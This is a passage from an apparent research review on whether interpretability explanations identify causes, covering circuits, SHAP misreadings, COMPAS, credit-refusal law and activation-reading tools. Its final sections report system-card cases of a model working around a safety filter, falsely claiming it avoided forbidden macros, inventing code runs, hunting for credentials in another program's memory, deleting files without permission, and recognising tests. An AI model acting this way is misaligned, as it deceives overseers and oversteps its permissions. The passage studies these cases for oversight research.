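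Chen and colleagues' results don't quite establish their conclusion that several mechanisms support the task side by side in normal operation. When they removed the first circuit from the full network, about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained, yet the network chose the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. Either the few shared connections are vital to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is silent. The search also selected the connections that gave right answers from about 32,500, so it may have assembled a mechanism that GPT-2 doesn't normally use. The same doubt arose about the disputed direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer.

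Yavuz's second experiment kept the rest of the network running. The models answered two-step questions. In one, they had to identify the main character of *The Lion King* (Simba) to reach the answer, "Scar". For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which often switched the model's answer to the first step's answer, such as "Simba". He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to switch the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in a third.

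In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group switched the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. Both subsets may still be part of one mechanism. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the preference for "Scar" by 1, and the preference starts just below 4. Any four neurons are then enough to switch the answer, so the group contains three separate subsets that work, though all 12 neurons do the same job. Yavuz found that the effects did roughly add up in this way. Separate subsets were also more common when the model's initial preference was weak (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13), as expected if a subset only has to cross a threshold. He chose the dividing line between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

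Circuits also vary with the prompts used to find them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found little overlap between circuits for different wordings of the same task, even in models with few connections to choose from. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different structures could replace one another in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A difference between two circuit diagrams is therefore not good evidence that a model handles two kinds of prompt differently.

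### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The alignments in Méloux and colleagues' experiment matched variables to groups of neurons. Researchers can also use a more flexible mapping, which first transforms the activations and then matches variables to parts of the result. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it if there is no limit on the mapping.

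The key assumption is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. A mapping can then use the activations to identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. Another assumption is that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. So when an intervention changes a variable, the mapping can translate the new value into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be numbered, and that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. IIA is then 100%, but the mapping is what computes the algorithm's variables.

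In the XOR network, no mapping from A and B could make the wrong account fit. A and B each have the same value for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), so they don't preserve which input was on. Larger networks seldom lose this much information about their inputs.

The experiments show that such mappings also occur in practice, and that an IIA of 100% from one of them is very little evidence about the model. For the John and Mary task, the algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a neural network as the mapping, IIA was near 100% even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. One model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, but the most flexible mapping fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began.

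### Restricting the mapping

One response is to allow only simple mappings, such as the linear ones DAS normally uses. On the John and Mary task, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only after the model had finished training. But the restriction makes sense only if networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because a linear mapping may miss a real mechanism, while a flexible one may indicate a mechanism that doesn't exist. They see no principled way to choose a level of complexity between the two.

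As with probes, fitting the same mapping to an untrained copy of the network measures how much of the IIA comes from the mapping. If a linear mapping works on the trained model but fails on the untrained copy, that is decent evidence that training created something the algorithm describes. It doesn't rule out other algorithms that would also pass.

Sutter and colleagues add that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists. That mapping may be extremely overfitted, so that it fits the known inputs but fails on new ones. Researchers can check for this by testing a mapping on inputs unlike those they used to fit it, such as sentences with new names and a different structure.

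### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses to their own results. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which explanation is right, because many circuits may be about equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation. Stricter tests might help. IIA checks only the parts an account mentions, whereas full causal abstraction would also require a justification for leaving out the others.

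Another response is to accept several explanations as long as each one predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists do something similar with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same observations. This seems reasonable when the explanations make the same predictions for every input. But two circuits whose predictions match on a set of test prompts may still differ on other inputs, and someone relying on one to predict a model's failures would need to know which is right.

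An account is more convincing if it correctly predicts something that nobody used to develop it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from models trained so that most of their weights are zero. In one of them, the researchers traced a circuit that tracks how deeply brackets are nested. It represents depth by the strength of one feature, averaged over the text so far. If this is right, adding more text should dilute the average and make the model misjudge the depth. The researchers tried this, and the model did misjudge it. So did ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits they had not traced. This doesn't prove that the ordinary models use the same circuit, since other mechanisms could also fail on long texts, but few rival descriptions that fit a network's normal behaviour would have led anyone to try this input.

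## When do correlational explanations mislead the people who rely on them?

A correlational explanation can be enough for someone who only wants to predict a model's output. Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants because of high debt, and people with high debt usually also have late payments. Someone given an explanation based on late payments could predict most rejections correctly, even if the model doesn't use late payments at all.

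Suppose a lender's model relies on debt, but an explanation attributes its decisions to late payments. The explanation would mislead an applicant who uses it to decide what to change and spends a year paying on time without reducing her debt. It would also predict the model's decisions badly if the lender opened a branch in a town where people with high debts pay on time. A loan officer who already expects late payments to matter has little reason to check whether the explanation is right. These mistakes are possible because debt and late payments are correlated. If they varied independently, the explanation would predict badly and someone would probably notice.

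### Reading a score as advice

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied how people with no training in machine learning read explanations of a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. They showed nine people the SHAP scores for one applicant. All nine could identify the features that had contributed most, but four also treated the sign and size of a contribution as a guide to what changing the feature would do. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and should be raised.

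A feature's negative contribution doesn't show whether a person would need to raise or lower that feature to get a better result. If a model gives better scores to people with about three loans, someone with none and someone with nine could both get a negative contribution from their number of loans, even though the first would need more loans and the second fewer.

Xuan and colleagues tested 316 people online. Some saw SHAP scores, and others saw curves showing how the model's prediction for one applicant changes as a single feature varies and the rest stay fixed. Six of the ten test questions had no answer in the explanation, and participants could choose "cannot tell from this explanation". Without further help, they recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable questions with SHAP scores and 16.4% with the curves.

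The curves come from rerunning the model on altered inputs, so they are causal evidence about the model, but people still misread them. In the interviews, for example, one participant took the steepest curve to mark the feature that had affected the current score most. Evidence from an intervention can mislead as easily as a correlation if readers use it to answer a question that the experiment did not test.

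Showing people more explanations did not reliably help. One interviewee misread a curve, then took its apparent agreement with the SHAP scores as confirmation. A chatbot that pointed out what an explanation could not answer raised recognition of unanswerable questions to 49.7% for SHAP and 34.3% for the curves. When it also supplied an explanation that answered the question, recognition rose to 65.7% and 60.6%. Participants took the test without the chatbot, so they had learned something from it. Their accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, so they were not simply answering "cannot tell" more often.

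### What data scientists overlooked

People trained in machine learning can be misled too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers built six common problems into the task. In one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions spike at 38. Four of the 11 noticed. In another, education appeared in two columns, which split its importance between them, and three noticed.

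On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

That participant was using a model that adds up separate curves, one for each feature, so the chart showed exactly what the model computed. The participant mistook a fact about the model for a fact about incomes. Sarpong and Commey consider a related confusion, between feature scores and causal effects, a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

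Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across both groups, roughly two thirds rated its readiness highly. Only 1.9–5.6% of participants, depending on the chart, could accurately describe what the score axis measured.

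People with more experience gave lower deployment ratings, so expertise seems to have helped somewhat. Survey participants were considering a hypothetical deployment and couldn't explore the data, so they might have been more careful with a model of their own.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

People often recommend explanations for discovering that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital watermark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They altered the training images so that one class carried a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the mark, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the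 marked class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched whichever mark was added.

They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings for the spurious model.

| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
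|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Training images that influenced the prediction | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people who had no warning more doubtful of the model, but only as far as the neutral midpoint. Only the concept scores led people who had a warning to reject the model. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, so someone has to suspect the right concept first.

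The highlighting methods also produced false alarms. On images with a hospital tag, they tended to highlight the tag even when the model ignored it. These highlights had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to those expected from a model that relied only on the tag, and the researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. A reader could therefore reject a sound model. Adding the tag to an image and running the model again shows whether the model uses the tag, but this also requires someone to suspect the tag.

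*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some methods can reveal an unknown shortcut. However, it evaluates the explanations rather than how people use them, and a reader may not notice the information even when an explanation contains it.

People may also notice that a system relies on a shortcut and not object. Müller and Klausing (2026, *When more precision is worse*) showed 59 people the decisions of a simulated AI system that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Each explanation was a set of five other images that supposedly activated the system in the same way. If all five had the same background as the original, the system was relying on it. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity raises doubts about whether a system will work on new images.

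Participants gave the system an average of 60.1 points out of 100 when the person in the images was as far from the tracks as in the original, and 48.5 when the distance differed. Matching the background made no significant difference, with averages of 55.0 for matching backgrounds and 53.6 for varied ones. 67.8% of participants rated the two within five points of each other, 23.7% preferred matching backgrounds, and 8.5% preferred varied ones. The participants never saw the system fail in a new location, and seeing that might have changed their minds.

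### Explanations that match expectations

Law students were 9.8 times likelier to trust a biased classifier if they saw an explanation that left out race and gender and cited factors they considered relevant, rather than the classifier's actual rules, according to Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*

It is less clear that explanations mislead people by confirming what they already believe. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), participants found conflicting explanations useful even though these did not help them detect false claims. The researchers suspected confirmation bias but found no strong evidence that these explanations reinforced it more than other explanations did. Participants mostly kept their first answer whatever explanation they saw.

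Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations of fairness in parole decisions. Participants agreed with the AI system 58.9% of the time without the explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

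The explanation format that misleads people most also depends on their experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion. This happened most with text explanations among people with no experience of AI (73.3% of cases) and with bar charts among experienced people (59.0%).

### The dispute over COMPAS

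An outside investigator who can't run a model may have only correlations. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Part of its evidence was a regression, which estimates how a score varies with each of several factors while holding the others fixed. Black defendants tended to get higher scores even after the regression accounted for age, sex and criminal history.

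*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) objected that the regression treated the effect of age on COMPAS scores as a straight line, whereas the scores fall steeply with age among young people and more slowly later. Black defendants in the data also tend to be younger.

An invented example shows how this can create an apparent effect of race. Suppose a score depends only on age.

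| | Age 20 (score 10) | Age 40 (score 4) | Age 60 (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in group A | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| People in group B | 0 | 150 | 150 |

In a regression with a straight line for age and a separate term for group, the score falls by 0.15 points a year. Group A is 20 years younger on average, which at that rate accounts for 3 of the 4 points by which its average score is higher (7 against 3). The regression attributes the remaining point to group membership. If A had 300 people and B had 100, with the same split between ages, the regression would put A 1 point *lower* than B at the same age. A wrong assumption about age therefore makes the estimate for race unreliable, but not necessarily too high.

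The objection only partly applies to ProPublica's published code, which sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). Bands like these would give the right answer in the example. But they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, so an age difference within a band could still appear as an effect of race.

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the real effect of age from COMPAS scores. They assumed that every input except age and age at first arrest can only raise the score. The lowest score at each age should then belong to people with no criminal history, and a curve through these lowest scores should show the contribution of age. The curve fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, 0.032 up to 50, and 0.021 after that, whereas COMPAS's documentation implies a straight line.

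They then subtracted this curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error only slightly, for example from 0.572 to 0.562 with a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 with the most accurate method. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, after accounting for age and criminal history.

An input that improves prediction only slightly can still have an effect that matters to a defendant. Adding race to the linear model reduced the squared error by 0.572² − 0.562², or about 0.011. A gap of g points between two equally large groups accounts for g²/4 of the squared error if group membership is unrelated to the other inputs. A fall of 0.011 would then mean a gap of about 0.2 points, roughly the effect of four years of age on a defendant under 33. This rough calculation suggests that similar accuracy with and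 without race is weak evidence that race, or something correlated with it, has no effect.

The missing data are a larger obstacle. Rudin and colleagues had no answers to the 12 questionnaire items about work and education or the 10 about drug use. These answers could raise the scores of Black defendants even if COMPAS doesn't use race as an input. The list of inputs is also disputed. Rudin and colleagues describe a model based on 137 variables, but COMPAS's owner, equivant, states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) adds that risk assessment datasets can contain many measurement biases and errors.

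The public records can show that scores vary with race and that formulas with and without race predict the scores about equally well, but not which answers raised a particular defendant's score. Finding that out would require changing one answer on the questionnaire and recalculating the score, which Rudin and colleagues couldn't do because they had no access to the formula.

### Reasons for refusing credit

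US lenders can run their own models, and they must give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, set this requirement. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. This seems to rule out naming a feature that the model does not use, even if the feature predicts refusals well. A lender that took its reasons from conditional SHAP or a surrogate model could make this mistake.

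But the rule doesn't require a factor whose change would alter the decision. The commentary allows several ways to choose the reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 100.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 28 |
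| Income | 40 | 38 |
| Total | 75 | 101 |

The lender would name debt and credit history. Bringing debt to the average would raise the total to only 90, and doing the same for credit history would raise it to 88, so neither change alone would reverse the refusal. The lender also doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short.

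Another permitted method compares the applicant's points with the average for all applicants. For a simple points system like this one, that difference equals the marginal SHAP score. For a neural network, however, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same score may not show whether raising a feature would help.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies whether or not the circulars are still in effect.

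### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

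The article doesn't mention causes, or changes that would have led to a different result, so its text supports two readings. A lender might argue that a list of important features covers the "main elements", while an applicant might argue that an explanation is not meaningful unless it shows what made the difference.

The EU's Court of Justice has come closer to a causal standard under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment, the court said that it could be sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, but it did not require this kind of explanation.

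Experts disagree about whether feature scores would satisfy the GDPR. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), two participants thought SHAP charts might mislead people, while another thought they helped people understand the model. One participant expected customers could contest a decision even if they did not understand the chart.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main rules on high-risk systems. Because Article 86 covers only these systems, a delay could affect when people can use the right it grants in practice. Anyone relying on that right may want to check the amended timetable.

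## Can an overseer find the cause without running the experiment?

A rejected applicant can't rerun the model that turned her down, and even a developer who can rerun a model may have no clean experiment to try. Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test, and the developer wants to know whether it did so because it recognised the test. It may be impossible to remove every sign of a test from the prompt, but the developer can still read the conversation and the model's activations and judge the cause from them. Researchers can check how reliable such judgements are by making them about behaviours where the experiment is possible and comparing them with the experimental results.

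### Predicting what a model does on altered inputs

*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's output on altered versions of an input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed a version in which a reader sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then either infers what the model would do with a different input or decides that they can't tell from the explanation. A good explanation lets the reader make predictions for many other inputs, and those predictions are correct.

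Some of those predictions would be correct without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore measures only how much an explanation improves the predictions, as Mayne and colleagues did in their tests of self-explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model.

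This tests for causes only if the altered inputs separate the cause from its correlates. Otherwise, an explanation that names a correlate, like late payments in the lending example, will pass.

### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of such edits. Their four-step system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), uses AI agents to find odd behaviour in a model and work out what causes it.

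1. **Sample.** Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flag unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
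4. **Verify.** Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

For one prompt, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first argument, then adds the second. With the arguments 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

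| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Keep the names and add a comment on what each one does | 73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

Gemma traced the arithmetic correctly step by step but seems to have relied instead on the names "max" and "min", which suggest the limits of a range. Both names contributed to the error, since replacing only "max" cut it to about 17% and replacing only "min" cut it to about 7%. The last row of the table rules out the surrounding code as the main cause.

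Karvonen and colleagues take their correct answers only from the measured effects of the edits, because many of the agent's written explanations probably leave out something important or are partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" gives a true claim, and adding the comment would give a false one. The edit to "upper" and "lower" changed the rate by 30 points, so it fits neither category.

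The wide gap between the thresholds reduces the effect of chance, since with 30 responses on each side, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims are also hard to rule out by common sense, because the agent had selected each of those edits as worth trying.

For Gemma, the process produced 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims that had a vague mechanism, that a second agent could not reproduce, or that changed several things at once. They also balanced true and false claims, which left 1,294.

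### Three tools that read activations

The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could tell true claims from false ones without running the edits. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call a tool up to five times to read the model's activations. Of the three tools, one used sparse autoencoders with labelled features, and the other two answered in ordinary sentences.

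An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The agent chooses a stretch of the conversation and asks the oracle, for example, what the model is planning there. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that these oracles matched or beat earlier methods on tests of finding hidden facts about a model.

A *natural-language autoencoder* needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training reduces the average of

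‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the two. The autoencoders they evaluated recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true. The researchers begin by training the verbalizer to summarise passages, and this, together with a penalty for drifting too far in later training, keeps its output readable.

The texts contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the passage this way, not claims about what the model was thinking.

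Their method does allow a causal test of a reading. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, the autoencoder's text suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the text to describe a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. But an agent in the CHIVE test was only allowed to read, because changing the prompt would have given it the answer and changing the activations would nearly have done so.

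### No gain over reading the conversation

None of the tools helped. The table shows the results for claims about Gemma, with three models as the predictor. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
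|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

With Opus as the predictor, Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens the agent could read at once. The change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and no difference was statistically significant. Gemini did markedly worse with the two autoencoders. The tools also gave no gain for a second model, Qwen3-8B, or on the unfiltered set of claims. The researchers left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, but it did not succeed.

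Each tool's readings changed the agent's yes-or-no verdict on 8–16% of claims, usually to "this edit will have no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, the agent's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Its overall accuracy fell by about 2 points.

The agent judged some cases correctly and others incorrectly. In one, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that explicitly stating that the chatbot must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The readings contained no sign that Gemma represented the difference between models that write text and models that don't, so the agent correctly lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25.

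In another case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. An agent that saw only the conversation gave the claim a probability of 0.56. The autoencoder's texts were about famous streamers, of whom xqc is one, and the agent with those texts gave the claim a lower probability of 0.32.

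The readings usually described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt the claim was about, but not how they were connected. Among 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output included a statement that one caused the other in only 3 cases (0.6%). Reading every token of the conversation raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared more often, for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Predicting from these hints alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, and adding them to the prediction from the conversation raised its AUROC by only 0.001. The agent was therefore inferring causes from things that occurred together, as it could already do from the conversation alone.

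### Why the tools find hidden quirks

The same kinds of tools have done well in *auditing games*, where researchers train a quirk into a model and ask an agent to uncover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents on an intentionally misaligned model. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder found the cause of the misalignment more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the model's training data.

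Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the cause appears in the text. If a model has been trained to keep the word "moon" secret, an auditor can read the activations where its reply begins and look for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation, and "moon" stands out. In the randomNum case, the words "max" and "min" are in the prompt, along with everything else that might have caused the mistake, so a list of active concepts doesn't single out the one that mattered.

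It is unclear whether better tools would fix this. The activations may contain the link between a word and its effect even though current tools don't extract it. If so, training tools on CHIVE's results could help. Or one layer's activations may not contain the link, and finding it would require tracing the computation through the network's weights.

Supporters often value these tools for suggesting hypotheses that other methods then test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models descriptions of this behaviour and three others from the same paper. For each behaviour, the cause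 was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

Four published cases are a small sample, and the researchers who described the behaviours already knew the causes. But if a capable model can list the likely causes by itself, the harder job is working out which one is right, and the tools made no difference to that.

### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's results can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed two models their own conversations and trained them to answer yes or no to claims about what an edit would change. Claude Opus ran the investigations for Qwen3-8B, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself.

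After training, both models were much better at judging claims from investigations outside the training set, including some that used prompts from a different source. They scored within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. They also improved on planted hints, which they had not seen in training. This training generalized further than Hase and Potts's training on hints, which barely helped with ordinary changes to a question.

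Some results were weaker than the averages suggest. In one test, users added their own opinion to a question about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. The larger model never gave that answer before training. After training, it did so in 11% of the cases where it was true and none where it was false, so an overseer relying on its answers would have missed 89% of the verdicts that the user's opinion had changed.

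Karvonen and colleagues tested whether training a model on its own behaviour works because the model has *privileged access*, meaning information about its internal state that an outsider lacks. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other, using the same examples for both. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training seems to have taught them facts about a particular model's behaviour that any similar model could learn.

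This result may not hold for every task. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Belinda Li and others found privileged access in the same two models, using a test with planted hints. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped prediction slightly more than explanations from other models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile, or may appear only after more training on tasks as varied as theirs.

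A third kind of training, meant to be more useful, taught models to write out the causes of a behaviour and the experiments that would demonstrate them. Weaker models made better predictions after reading these explanations, but the strongest made worse ones. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. They hurt only the strongest models because those already predicted well from the conversation alone, while weaker models had little accuracy to lose.

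Qwen3-8B also learned to say that hints had influenced it whether or not they had. In the dispute test, it attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 82% of those where it hadn't. An overseer who counted only how often the model admitted being influenced would think the training had worked.

### Readings in Anthropic's system cards

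Anthropic already uses such tools to judge its own models and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes both readings of activations and experiments that changed them. Most of this work used earlier versions of the model.

In one session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a way for the user to add the setting later. As it wrote the plan, sparse autoencoder features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer's text described the task as legitimately needing the setting. Anthropic concluded that the model saw its workaround as legitimate and that the features showed only that it was getting around a check. Someone more suspicious could take the secrecy features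 as a sign that the model knew the workaround was wrong. The features and the verbalizer's text are compatible with both interpretations.

In another session, the model had instructions not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to the script stating that it had not. The verbalizer's text described the line as a trick to fool a grader, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned grading. Anthropic notes that it did not test whether these unspoken thoughts affected what the model wrote.

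Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes similar findings from a natural-language autoencoder. In one conversation, the model could not run code but told the user that its new game strategy won decisively "in my runs". The autoencoder's text indicated that the model represented these runs as invented. The card's section on these findings reports no steering experiments. A careful reader of the conversation could have worked out that the runs never happened, but not whether the model represented them as invented.

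The card for Mythos Preview shows how much an intervention can add to correlational evidence. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to finish a task and searched for them in another program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory directly. An overseer might expect from this correlation that strengthening the feature would make the search more likely.

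Anthropic tested this by steering, which revealed effects that the reading alone could not have shown. Strengthening the feature made the model search less, because it more often stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but in that case the model continued the task by ordinary means without considering the risky route. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the action and its badness, so a little can make the model consider the action, while a lot makes it refuse. In some other settings, moderate strengthening did increase the bad behaviour.

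In another steering experiment, Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue from that point many times. Adding activation patterns for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and do more damage, which few people would have guessed. Patterns for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher levels of the positive patterns, so here the correlation matches the effect of the intervention.

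Safety tests provide the clearest example of the two kinds of evidence working together. The verbalizer found signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being evaluated in 7.6% of its turns in automated audits, including the few turns in which the model said so. It found unspoken signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar differences in Claude Opus 4.6, and rewriting test scenarios to be more realistic reduced the signs. This is good evidence that the readings track the model's suspicion, but it doesn't show that the suspicion changes how the model behaves.

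To find that out, Anthropic suppressed three activation patterns related to being tested or watched, and used unrelated patterns as a control. Misbehaviour in the audits rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Suppression had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Recognising a test seems to account for some of the model's good behaviour, but even with the patterns suppressed, the model scored better in the audits than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. As with other interventions on activations, suppressing a pattern may remove more than the labelled concept.

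### What the test may have missed

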